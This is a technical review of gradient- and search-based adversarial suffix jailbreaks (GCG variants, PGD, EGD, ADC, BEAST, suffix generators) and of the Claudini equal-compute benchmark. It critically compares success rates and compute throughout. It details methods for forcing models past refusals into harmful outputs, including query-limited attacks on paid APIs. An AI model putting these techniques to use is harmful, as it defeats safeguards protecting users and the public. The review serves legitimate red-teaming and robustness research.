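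*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces a variant of GCG that chooses which position to change by testing instead of by gradient. At each step, the variant tries one replacement at every position, then uses the rest of the step's tests on the position where the loss fell most. The first round takes 20 tests for a 20-token suffix, and each test suggests how well other replacements at that position might do. In getting Vicuna-7B to output exact strings, the variant needed about half as many loss evaluations as GCG to reach the same success rate.

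They also ran this variant without the gradient, drawing replacements at random from the whole vocabulary. It still did about 30% better than the original GCG. Both variants choose positions in the same way, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of how much the gradient helps. Without the gradient, the attack needs roughly one and a half times as many tests. The gradient's benefit is modest for a ranking that covers the entire vocabulary, but Vicuna is an easy target, and the gradient may help more on a model such as Llama-2.

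### Removing positions altogether

In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) try to find and delete the suffix positions that don't matter. Each position gets a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, that multiplies the token's embedding. The attack adjusts the masks along with the suffix, and an extra term in the loss rewards small masks, so a mask stays near 1 only if the token helps the attack. When a mask falls below a threshold, the program deletes the token and restores it if the loss then rises.

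Mu and colleagues tested the method on 50 AdvBench requests with three models, using 512 candidates and 250 steps, and judged success by checking responses for refusal phrases. On average, the method deleted 4.1% of the tokens in 20-token suffixes, which is less than one token, and 7.5% in 30-token suffixes, or about two. They conclude that most tokens contribute to the attack.

Even so, they report that the attacks took 17% less time on average. The average hides large differences:

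| Target model | GCG, 20 tokens | Mask-GCG, 20 tokens | GCG, 30 tokens | Mask-GCG, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,097 s | 779 s | 1,286 s | 819 s |
| Vicuna-7B | 74 s | 63 s | 117 s | 116 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,635 s | 1,500 s | 1,960 s | 1,856 s |

Shorter sequences can't explain a drop of 29% or 36% on Llama-2-7B, because deleting one token from a sequence of about 60 reduces the computation by less than 2%, and the attack still tests 512 candidates per step. Even a small reduction in length does shrink the number of possible suffixes exponentially, as Mu and colleagues argue, but GCG tries only a tiny fraction of them.

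The attacks probably stopped when they succeeded, since attacks on Vicuna took a fifteenth as long as attacks on Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size. If so, the times mainly reflect how soon each attack succeeded. That varies a lot between runs, and 50 requests may not be enough to average out the variation.

The ASR stayed at 77% on average for 20 tokens and fell from 81% to 78% for 30. The paper points out that the two methods' confidence intervals overlap for one of the larger changes, from 74% to 66% on Llama-2-13B. However, with 50 requests per method, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 26 points to a gain of about 10, so the data are compatible with a serious loss as well as with none.

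### Changing several tokens in one step

GCG changes one token per step, so replacing a whole 20-token suffix takes at least 20 steps. Changing several tokens at once can be faster, but only while helpful swaps are common. Suppose that each swap on the shortlist has a chance q of lowering the loss, that swaps don't interact, and that three swaps made together are sure to lower the loss only if each would do so alone. Early in a search, q might be one half, in which case about 64 of 512 random triples would consist entirely of helpful swaps. If q later falls to 1%, a batch of 512 single swaps still contains about five helpful ones, but only one triple in a million consists entirely of helpful swaps.

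This is a good reason to change many positions early in the search and few later, as Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG) does. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, developed ACG and claims that it is 38 times faster than GCG. This figure does not show how much of the speedup comes from shorter steps and how much from fewer steps. It also depends heavily on the limit set for the GCG runs, because every failed attack runs to that limit. The claimed speedup is far larger than the 1.5 to 8 times that the academic papers report for similar changes, and it needs an independent comparison.

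*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes MC-GCG, a multi-coordinate method that combines token changes in order of loss instead of at random. Each step starts like GCG, by testing a batch of single-token changes. The attack then takes the p candidates with the lowest loss and merges them one at a time: the best change, then the best two together, then the best three, and so on. It tests these merged suffixes too and keeps the best. One step achieves as much as several GCG steps when the changes work well together, and when they interfere with one another, the attack keeps a merged suffix with fewer changes.

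The merged suffixes add little time to each step, because p is small compared with the batch. In the MAGIC study, a step took 9.3 seconds with the full MC-GCG method and 8.9 seconds with GCG. In the same study, the merging rule by itself raised the ASR on Llama-2-7B from 54% to 72% and reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 418.

MC-GCG is usually tested with a target string that has the model describe its own answer as harmful and a starting suffix taken from an earlier attack. The Faster-GCG study tested MC-GCG with both and measured an ASR of 89.6% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 58.2% for GCG. On the other four models, MC-GCG scored 3 to 20 points lower than GCG. Many published tests rely on Llama-2, so a method can look strong because it suits that model.

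Merging does not always combine well with other changes. When Xu and colleagues added multi-coordinate updates to TAO-Attack, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 85% and the average number of steps rose from 243 to 325. They explain that TAO-Attack switches between two loss functions, so large changes made for one can overshoot after the switch to the other.

MAC, by Yihao Zhang and Zeming Wei, uses momentum to try to get more out of each step. It ranks tokens by a mixture of the current and earlier gradients, to smooth out erratic changes. Momentum is standard in training neural networks, where successive gradients are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but in GCG each swap makes the earlier gradients out of date. The MAGIC study found hardly any benefit on Llama-2-7B. MAC had an ASR of 56%, compared with 54% for GCG, a difference of one success in 50, and it took an average of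 503 steps, compared with 510.

### When queries are the main cost

An attacker who can reach a model only through a paid interface has to limit the number of queries. Greedy Coordinate Query, also by Hayase and colleagues, keeps the number down by using a proxy model that runs on the attacker's own hardware.

1. The attack keeps a buffer of the 128 best suffixes it has found but not yet explored.
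2. It takes the best one and creates 8,192 neighbours, each with one random token replaced.
3. The proxy model computes the loss of all 8,192.
4. The attack queries the target model about the 32 neighbours with the lowest proxy loss.
5. Any that are better than the worst suffix in the buffer replace it.

The buffer keeps a suffix that comes a close second, which GCG would discard. Hayase and colleagues had to compute the loss one target token at a time because of the interface they used. They could stop as soon as a suffix was certain to be worse than everything in the buffer, which cut the cost by about 30%.

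The attack targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and used Mistral 7B as the proxy. It succeeded only if the model produced one of 574 harmful strings exactly, a stricter standard than compliance with a request. The ASR was 79.6% with a limit of 10 cents per string and 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. By May 2024, later changes to OpenAI's interface had made the loss much more expensive to obtain.

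Much of the attack's success came from its starting suffix. Hayase and colleagues began with a suffix that repeated the target string, and in 28% of cases this suffix worked without any search. When they began with random tokens, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

The attack saves far more queries than compute. Each step runs 8,192 suffixes through a 7-billion-parameter proxy, 16 times as many as GCG tests on its target. Hayase and colleagues' standard attacks on open models test 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, which they say is nearly 400 times the number of queries they allowed for GPT-3.5. That implies the GPT-3.5 attack used about 650 queries per string, or 20 steps, and some 164,000 passes through the proxy, compared with 256,000 through the target in standard GCG. Screening on this scale makes sense if queries cost money and local computation doesn't, but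 not if the attacker runs both models.

Their results on open models depended heavily on the proxy. The attack produced 79.1% of the strings when Vicuna-7B was both target and proxy, but only 38.8% when the proxy was Vicuna-13B, a model from the same family. In these tests the attack used the proxy's gradients to choose the shortlist but still tested 512 candidates per step on the target, so exact testing did not fully make up for the poorer shortlist. Testing on the target was still essential, because suffixes optimised entirely on Vicuna-13B and then tried on Vicuna-7B produced none of the strings.

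### How the comparisons treat GCG

The researchers took some care to make their comparisons fair. The MAGIC study ran its timing experiments on the same hardware with the same code, and argues that running time is the measure closest to practical experience. Li and colleagues gave all attacks in the GCG family the same batch size and number of steps in their Faster-GCG tests. Xu and colleagues ran each method with its recommended settings. But none of these choices ensured that GCG itself was tuned. Equal settings suit methods designed for small batches, and GCG's recommended settings date from 2023, before anyone had studied how it performs with fewer candidates.

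The MAGIC and TAO-Attack papers report the same nine ASRs for GCG, MAC and probe sampling on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, although MAGIC specifies 512 candidates and up to 1,000 steps, and TAO-Attack specifies 256 candidates and 500 steps. Both papers probably reused the figures from one earlier set of runs. If so, the 54% for GCG on Llama-2 is a single measurement on 50 requests, not two independent ones, and any error in it affects both comparisons.

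TAO-Attack's main result is an ASR of 100% on all three models, against 54% for GCG on Llama-2. Xu and colleagues judged success by refusal phrases, then GPT-4 Turbo, then a human check. But each TAO-Attack run began with a suffix that had already been optimised for 1,000 steps on an easier request. Because MC-GCG also reached 100%, Xu and colleagues recognised that the comparison was not very informative and added tests in which every attack began from the same plain suffix. In these tests on Llama-2, TAO-Attack had an ASR of 92% and averaged 305 steps, while MC-GCG had an ASR of 68% and averaged 604.

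Their component tests show that most of this gain has nothing to do with candidate choice:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | ASR | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, with the target string from MC-GCG | 55% | 702 |
| The same, ranking by direction first | 65% | 620 |
| Direction first, with a loss that also penalises refusals | 100% | 261 |
| The same, with a further penalty on harmless continuations | 100% | 243 |

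The new ranking accounts for 10 of the 45 points. All the success rates in these tests are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 requests. If so, the 10 points represent two requests. Xu and colleagues also applied the ranking to MC-GCG, and the success rate again rose 10 points, from 65% to 75%. Stronger evidence is that, on requests where both rules succeeded, the loss fell faster and varied less with direction-first ranking than with GCG's.

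The change that raised the ASR to 100% also replaced MC-GCG's target string. Adding that string back to the full TAO-Attack lowered its ASR to 65%, so the rise from 65% to 100% combines the benefit of the new loss with the benefit of removing a harmful target string.

TAO-Attack's new loss makes each step slower, because the attack has to generate text and evaluate it. A step took 6.1 to 7.1 seconds with TAO-Attack and 5.7 seconds with MC-GCG. In the component tests, TAO-Attack needed 243 steps on average and MC-GCG needed 582. At those speeds, an attack would take about 25 to 29 minutes with TAO-Attack and 55 minutes with MC-GCG. TAO-Attack therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2.4, but the time by a factor of only about two.

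TAO-Attack did much less well in the competing Faster-GCG study, which ran it with 64 candidates and 500 steps. Its average ASR over five models was 66.7%, compared with 65.8% for GCG. It was 11 points better than GCG on Llama-2 and 8 points worse on Llama-3.1. These runs tested an eighth as many candidates as Xu and colleagues allowed in their tests that started from a plain suffix, and the judges were different, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that TAO-Attack's advantage depends on the model and the budget.

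The starting suffix may matter more than any of these rules. In the MAGIC study, plain GCG on Llama-2 took an average of 510 steps when it started from the usual row of exclamation marks and 64 when it started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. The ASR rose from 54% to 68%. Finding such a suffix takes up to 1,000 steps, but an attacker does this only once, which adds at most 20 steps per request over a set of 50. Including those steps, the average still falls by a factor of six, without any change to GCG's 2023 method of choosing candidates.

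## Attacks that avoid large-scale candidate testing, as tested by their authors

The variants of GCG described so far all build a list of candidates and test at least some of them on the target model. Other attacks instead run gradient descent on mixtures of tokens, change tokens at random, take tokens from the target model's predictions, or train a second model to write the suffix.

### Mixtures of tokens

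In a continuous relaxation, each suffix position holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so a position might hold 60% of one token and 40% of another. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. A small change in the weights makes a small change in the loss, so ordinary gradient descent works and adjusts all 20 positions at once.

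Each step runs one forward and one backward pass of the model on the mixture of tokens. Most methods add a forward pass to measure the loss of the real tokens with the most weight in the mixture. If the backward pass skips the parameter gradients, a step with this extra pass takes about as much compute as 3 forward passes, compared with 514 for a GCG step. An attacker can therefore run about 171 steps with the compute of one GCG step.

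The mixture is hard to turn back into text. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, and the loss at x is (x − 0.1)². Token A lies at −1, token B at 1 and token C at 0.4. A mixture of 45% A and 55% B lies at exactly 0.1, so its loss is 0. Rounding to the token with the most weight gives B, with a loss of 0.81. Token C has a loss of only 0.09, but it has no weight in the mixture, and gradient descent will not add any because the loss is already at its minimum.

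Rounding to the nearest embedding would find C in this example. With thousands of dimensions, even the nearest embedding can be far away. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* describes a 2025 attack that alters a single embedding to make a model reason until it reaches its length limit. When its authors converted the optimised embedding into real tokens, the attack consistently failed because the conversion error was larger than it could tolerate.

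GBDA and PEZ, which scored 0% against Llama-2 in the tests by Zou and colleagues, were early attempts to reduce this rounding error. GBDA feeds the model random mixtures of tokens, and at a low "temperature" almost all of the weight in each mixture falls on a single token. But Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that nothing makes the underlying distribution settle on one token. PEZ removes the rounding error by rounding to real tokens before every forward pass. But it then relies on the gradient at a real token to predict the effect of switching to another, without GCG's exact tests to catch mistakes.

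### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers. Geisler and colleagues adapted it to text by changing the token weights directly and then correcting them.

1. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. The new weights may no longer add up to 1. The program subtracts the same amount from each and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.
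3. An entropy projection controls how spread out the weights are, using the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for weights of 0.6 and 0.4. To lower it to 0.32, the program moves the weights away from an even split, to 0.8 and 0.2.
4. The program takes the token with the most weight at each position, computes the true loss of the resulting text, and saves the text if it is the best so far.

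If the best text doesn't improve for a set number of steps, the attack restarts from that text. The correction in step 2 already removes most tokens. In one attack on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the number of tokens with any weight fell from about 65,000 to 10 per position.

The published pseudo-code seems to reverse the condition for the entropy projection. As printed, the step leaves a mixture unchanged if it is too spread out, and spreads it further if it is more concentrated than the target. The paper says the projection reduces the error from relaxation, so the authors' own program may be correct, but anyone who followed the pseudo-code literally would benefit little from this step.

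Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 requests against Vicuna-7B, and judged success by refusal matching. After 60 seconds of GPU time per request, the ASR was 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD completed 28.2 steps per second and GCG completed 0.3, a ratio of about 94. This roughly agrees with the pass counts, because GCG needed 258 passes per step with 256 candidates, the number used to fit in memory.

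At that speed, GCG had time for only about 18 steps, fewer than the number of tokens in the suffix. It still reached 83%, which shows how easy Vicuna is to attack under this judge, and a 4-point difference on 100 requests could be due to chance. The researchers had also tuned PGD's settings on 50 of the same requests. They based their claim that PGD is up to ten times faster instead on how soon each attack made the target string likely, on Vicuna and two Falcon models. They did not test Llama-2, on which weak attacks usually fail.

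PGD's times are also averages over 25 requests attacked in parallel. A batch of 25 takes about 0.9 seconds per step. A single request would not run 25 times faster than the batch, because one short sequence leaves most of a GPU idle. The speed therefore matters more for evaluating many requests than for attacking one.

The comparison with GBDA is cleaner because both methods ran at nearly the same speed and were extensively tuned, so the gap between 87% and 40% reflects how they handle the mixture. The entropy projection contributed little to the gap, since removing it raised PGD's average loss only from 0.078 to 0.085, with standard errors of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the gain to the choice of relaxation.

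### An outside test of PGD

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, compared their new method, exponentiated gradient descent (EGD), with GCG and PGD on 200 requests from four collections. They wrote their own version of PGD because Geisler and colleagues had not released theirs. They also tested an attack that optimises embeddings freely and rounds each to the nearest token at the end. They counted an attack as successful only if it satisfied two model judges, one of which had to give a score above 5.

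| Target model | GCG | PGD | EGD | Free embeddings, then rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 6.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 19.5% |
| MPT-7B | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 20.5% |

PGD did worse than GCG on four of the five models, and on all five when the required score was 10. But every method ran for the same number of steps, which gave PGD less than 1% of GCG's compute. The result therefore shows that PGD doesn't match GCG in the same number of steps, at least in this version and with these settings, but it doesn't contradict the claim that PGD is faster.

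Biswas and colleagues found that the error from relaxation stayed large even with the entropy projection. This could be due to a weakness of the method, or it could be because they followed the pseudo-code as printed.

EGD multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the step size, instead of adding to it. It then rescales the weights at each position so that they add up to 1, which keeps the mixture valid without the correction that PGD needs. A further term in the loss rewards mixtures in which one token has most of the weight. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, shows that the largest weight at each position rose markedly when this term and a second regularising term were added.

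EGD had a higher ASR than GCG on every model in the table, with less than 1% of the compute. With the stricter score, however, GCG was ahead on MPT, by 42.0% to 39.0%. GCG's ASRs are surprisingly low. It succeeded on 17 of 50 AdvBench requests with Vicuna, where other studies report ASRs near 99%. The stricter judges may explain much of this, but a weak GCG setup would also produce low ASRs, so EGD's lead needs confirmation from another group.

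### Tightening the mixture gradually

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADC, which lets the mixture spread freely at first and narrows it as the attack begins to succeed. Hu, Yu and colleagues found that the loss rises sharply when an attack rounds a spread-out mixture in a single step.

After each gradient step, ADC keeps only the S largest weights at each position and rescales them. S is exp(m), where m is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. S falls to 7.4 with two wrong tokens and 2.7 with one. With none, S is 1 and every position holds a single real token. When S isn't a whole number, the positions get different limits that average to S. In the paper's example, S is 1.2, so 4 of 20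 positions keep two tokens and 16 keep one. The formula can't produce 1.2, because its values jump from 1 to 2.7. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as the exponential of the loss, so it is unclear which version the program uses.

A test with fixed limits shows how much the gradual narrowing matters. Hu and colleagues measured these ASRs on AdvBench requests:

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
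|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

When an attack mixes three tokens at each position, rounding each mixture to a single token still gives text that works on Vicuna, but never on Llama-2. The difference between the mixture and the rounded text can therefore matter little on an easy model yet make an attack fail on a harder one. This is a reason for caution about PGD's results, which are on Vicuna and Falcon.

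ADC also depends on momentum, which hardly helped GCG in the MAGIC study. Without it, ADC's ASR on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a single gradient isn't very informative when most weights are zero, and that accumulating gradients over many steps makes up for this.

They also argue against using a softmax to keep the weights valid, as GBDA does in a randomised form. With a softmax, the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to its weight, so a token whose weight is near zero can hardly regain it. PGD and ADC can raise a weight from zero in one step. This may explain why PGD did so much better than GBDA, though neither study tested this explanation directly. EGD can restore a token faster than a softmax but more slowly than PGD and ADC. At its usual step size of 0.1, a token's weight could rise from one in a million to one in ten in a little over 100 steps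 if the gradient kept favouring it.

#### Two-thirds of the compute and half the time

ADC runs 16 searches at once from different random starts, for up to 5,000 steps each. At 3 passes per step, that is up to 240,000 passes, or 93% of the 257,000 in a standard GCG attack. (The paper prints GCG's total as 2.57 million, but its percentages are correct only for 257,000.) The claim of two-thirds of the compute applies to a variant called ADC+, which runs 8 searches and, if none succeeds, runs GCG on the best suffix for 100 steps. ADC+ therefore still relies on candidate testing for difficult cases, and those GCG steps account for up to 30% of its compute.

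Hu and colleagues tested their attack on 520 AdvBench requests, using HarmBench's classifier to judge success, and on 574 strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. The times are averages on an A100 GPU.

| Target model and task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, requests | 53.8%, 20.6 min | 96.2%, 11.1 min | 96.5%, 8.2 min |
| Vicuna-7B, requests | 99.4%, 3.0 min | 99.8%, 2.3 min | 99.8%, 1.6 min |
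| Zephyr-7B, requests | 98.1%, 13.2 min | 99.8%, 7.9 min | 98.8%, 6.1 min |
| Llama-2-7B, exact strings | 41.3%, 18.8 min | 32.6%, 21.5 min | 75.4%, 13.9 min |
| Vicuna-7B, exact strings | 90.6%, 5.8 min | 99.0%, 3.2 min | 100%, 2.0 min |
| Zephyr-7B, exact strings | 52.4%, 13.7 min | 92.9%, 7.1 min | 98.4%, 4.8 min |

The compute figures are upper limits for attacks that never succeed, while the times include early stopping. On Llama-2, ADC+ is faster mainly because 96% of its attacks on requests stopped early, compared with 53% for GCG. On Zephyr, GCG ran longer than it needed to because the stopping rule seems to have missed many of its successes. Only 68% of its attacks stopped early, but 98% succeeded, so about 30% ran for all 500 steps and still counted as successes.

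On the exact strings with Llama-2, plain ADC did worse than GCG and took longer. ADC+ did far better than both, although it ran only half as many searches as ADC before switching to GCG. Hu and colleagues report that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its step size is large and fixed. Gradient descent on mixtures seems to find a promising region with little computation, and exact tests on real tokens then refine the string. An ordinary GCG run spends most of its 500 steps reaching that region.

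On HarmBench, ADC+ succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama-2-7B, compared with 34.5% for GCG. With a version of Zephyr trained to resist GCG, ADC+ succeeded on 26.5%, compared with 0% for GCG. Both GCG figures, however, come from HarmBench's own published runs. *Claudini* tested 33 earlier methods at equal compute, including GBDA, PGD and ADC. The strongest on Qwen2.5-7B was a variant of I-GCG, which works on real tokens throughout.

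### Random search

Random search changes one or a few tokens of the suffix at random, runs the target model once, and keeps the change if the loss falls. It needs only the loss, not the gradient, so it also works on models whose weights are secret, provided the interface reveals enough about the output probabilities.

At first, random search uses far fewer tests per change than GCG. If half of all changes help, random search accepts one after two tests on average, while GCG runs all 512 and takes the best. GCG's change will usually be a larger improvement, but random search can make many small ones for the same compute. This advantage disappears later in the search. In the normal model, when the current suffix is 3σ better than the average candidate, about one candidate in 740 is an improvement, so random search needs about 740 tests on average to find one.

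Random search lacks the gradient's guidance about which tokens to try. Without it, the attack by Hayase and colleagues needed about one and a half times as many tests on Vicuna, even though it chose its positions carefully. A search that tests one change at a time may lose more by not using the gradient. Such a search also can't use a GPU efficiently unless many run in parallel, because each test depends on the result of the one before.

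### Tokens from the model's own predictions

BEAST builds its suffix from left to right instead of revising a complete one. It keeps k unfinished suffixes, called the beam. For each, it samples k next tokens from the target model's predictions, which gives k² longer suffixes, and it keeps the k with the lowest loss. Cardoso and colleagues note that the forward pass that scores a suffix also provides the predictions for its next token. The method therefore needs little computation beyond the tests.

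With k = 15, BEAST tests 225 candidates per step, nearly as many as some versions of GCG. But it takes only 40 steps, one for each token of the suffix, so it runs about 9,000 tests in all, or 3.5% of GCG's 256,000.

Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST reached an ASR of 98% on Vicuna-7B in 2.65 minutes with k = 15, and 66% in 10 seconds with k = 3. They used a lenient standard, counting an attack as successful if any of the model's five answers to a prompt contained no refusal phrase. But human raters judged 96% of a sample of 50 attacks on Vicuna successful, so leniency doesn't explain the result on that model. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 9% after one minute and 12% after two. The paper's main comparison covers three other attacks but not GCG, which did much better than BEAST in the later tests by Wang and colleagues and in *Claudini*.

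BEAST restricts its search in two ways. First, it can use only tokens that are plausible at that point according to the model's predictions, which excludes most of the odd combinations that GCG finds but makes its text easier to read. A filter that blocked any prompt less predictable than the ordinary requests lowered its ASR on Vicuna only from 89% to 70%. Second, BEAST never revises an earlier token, so if the suffix begins poorly, it can only add more tokens.

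Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG and BEAST on the task of activating features of Gemma 2 2B, with each run taking about 80 seconds. GCG found the text that activated the feature more strongly for 56.4% of 486 features. It did better on features from the model's early layers, while BEAST did slightly better on those from the last layers. The two methods tended to fail on different features, so the team combined them in ADAPT, which uses beam search to find a starting text and then swaps in tokens chosen using both the gradient and the model's predictions. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%. As with ADC+, the fast method worked best when a slower one refined its result.

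### Trained suffix generators

A suffix generator is a language model that an attacker trains to write adversarial suffixes. AmpleGCG learns from suffixes that GCG has already found, and AdvPrompter learns to write suffixes that read like ordinary text. A trained generator produces a suffix in seconds, so most of the compute goes into training rather than into each attack. The generator starts to save compute after C/(a − b) attacks, where C is the compute for training, a is the compute for an ordinary search and b is the compute for generating and checking suffixes. If the training data came from 300 full GCG runs, the generator has to replace more than 300 such runs before it saves any compute, because training and generation take compute too. It can save compute sooner only if other work had already produced the suffixes. Attackers often generate many suffixes for a request and keep those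 that work, which raises b and brings back some of the testing. A generator also reflects the models it learned from, so a developer who retrains the target model after every round of attacks may have to retrain the generator each time.

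## Comparisons that give every method the same compute

Many of the tests described so far gave every attack the same number of steps or let each one stop by its own rule. Neither approach shows how well an attack uses its compute, because a PGD step takes less than 1% of the FLOPs of a GCG step, and a probe-sampling step takes about a fifth as many as a GCG step. An equal-compute comparison gives each attack the same number of FLOPs and lets it take as many steps as they allow. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues compared 33 published methods this way.

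### Forcing random strings

Each attack had 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find a 15-token suffix that made the model output ten target tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained no request, so the attack had only the suffix to work with. The researchers excluded special tokens and token sequences that change when converted to text and back.

Random targets keep an attack from relying on what the model is already likely to say. An opening such as "Sure, here is" is a natural way to begin an answer, so an attack may need to change the model's behavior only slightly to produce it. A suffix that produces the random target should exist, because a suffix longer than the target has room for both the target and an instruction to repeat it, but no method found one.

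The researchers scored each method by its mean loss on strings they had not used for development, across five open models. They also removed the parts of each method that only make sense for harmful requests, such as penalties on refusals, judges that score answers, and extra weight on the first target token.

The paper's formula adds up the loss over the ten target tokens, but the reported values only make sense as averages per token. If the worst method's final loss of 17.8 were a sum, each random target token would have a probability of about 17%, which is implausibly high for a failed attack. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would result in a loss of about 11.8 per token, averaged over the five models. GCG's average of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token, so most of its runs probably came nowhere near producing the string. For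 the four larger models, the comparison mostly measures how close each method gets to the target string without producing it.

### Results with the published settings

The table gives the mean loss for some of the methods (lower is better). I-GCG appears twice because the researchers tested its parts separately. It mainly works by scaling down part of the gradient as it flows back through the model, so that more of it comes from the connections that bypass each layer's computation.

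| Attack | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3 (8B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, gradient scaling only | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| I-GCG, complete | 4.04 | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.43 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| MC-GCG | 6.58 | 3.56 | 4.23 | 1.87 | 3.17 | 3.88 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
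| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| MAGIC | 8.12 | 5.39 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 5.35 | 5.18 |
| Mask-GCG | 6.40 | 3.79 | 12.34 | 2.00 | 3.56 | 5.62 |
| ACG | 9.73 | 6.30 | 6.69 | 3.84 | 5.58 | 6.43 |

TAO-Attack averaged 3.26, almost level with the best result. Both TAO-Attack and I-GCG change how GCG ranks replacement tokens, and neither depends on testing fewer of them. This suggests that the experiments with predicted gradients understated how much the quality of the shortlist matters on a hard task, because they used only short runs.

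Small gaps in the averages may be noise. GCG's losses on Qwen have a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model's mean came from ten strings, the difference between two methods' overall averages would have a standard error of about 0.3 (less if the same strings were hard for both). I-GCG's lead of 1.2 over GCG would then be about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be noise, while probe sampling's lead of 0.33 would be only about one.

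Probe sampling should have been able to take several times as many steps as GCG within the budget, so such a small lead is disappointing. On Llama-2, where Zhao and colleagues reported a 12-point rise in ASR, the two losses are nearly equal. Either the extra steps helped little on this task, or each step reduced the loss less than a full GCG step would. The result doesn't support the claim that the filter makes the attack stronger, but it is consistent with the filter doing no harm.

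The methods that change several tokens at once perform very differently from one another. MC-GCG, which tests its merged suffixes and can fall back on a single change, did better than GCG on four of the five models. MAGIC, which changes several randomly chosen positions in every candidate, did worse than GCG on four. ACG, for which Haize Labs claims a 38-fold speed-up, did worse than GCG on all five. These results fit the calculation that random combinations of changes rarely help once few single changes do.

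With the same compute, continuous relaxation methods did no better than GCG on average. PGD tied with GCG, and EGD ended with a higher loss. In their original papers, PGD had been up to ten times faster than GCG, and EGD had beaten GCG with less than 1% of the compute.

ADC's results varied widely between models. On Gemma-2-2B, its loss was 0.27, or a probability of 76% per token, by far the lowest of any method in the table. On Qwen, its loss was 8.62, worse than GCG's. Part of this difference arises because the budget is fixed in FLOPs. A step on a 2-billion-parameter model takes about a third of the compute of a step on a 7-billion-parameter model, so every attack gets about three times as many steps on the smaller model. But GCG also got the extra steps on Gemma-2-2B and ended at a loss of 1.78, so they don't explain ADC's lead.

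A method's failure on one model can also distort its average. Mask-GCG's loss of 12.34 on Gemma-7B is about what a uniform guess over that model's 256,000 tokens would give. On the other four models, Mask-GCG's loss averaged 3.94 and GCG's averaged 4.28. The comparison fixes the suffix length, which prevents Mask-GCG from deleting tokens, so these figures don't show whether shorter suffixes save compute.

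#### The result for Faster-GCG

Faster-GCG's loss averaged about 11, only slightly better than a uniform guess. In the Faster-GCG paper's tests, the method had a lower loss than GCG on all five models with the same number of steps and candidates. A weaker ranking of candidates is unlikely to explain this reversal, because GCG's exact tests should still find some improvements from a random shortlist.

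A mismatch in settings seems more likely. Faster-GCG gives its distance penalty the same weight on every model. If the penalty is large compared with the gradient, the method considers only near neighbours of the current token, regardless of the gradient. The right weight depends on the scale of a model's embeddings and on the loss, and both vary between tasks and models. *Claudini* also cites the 2024 version of the method, whose settings may have differed from those in the 2026 revision. Settling the question would require running the method with several penalty weights. The result shows that Faster-GCG can fail badly outside its original test conditions, but it is weak evidence against penalising distance.

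BEAST did even worse, with an average of 13.58. The researchers repeated its beam search until the budget ran out and kept the best suffix, so a lack of compute doesn't explain the result. BEAST uses only tokens that are likely under the model, and a suffix that makes the model output ten unrelated tokens probably has to contain unlikely ones.

### What tuning changes

To find out how much of each method's result came from its settings, the researchers then tuned the 25 best methods with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. Optuna ran 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers then tested the 12 most successful configurations on new strings, on all five models.

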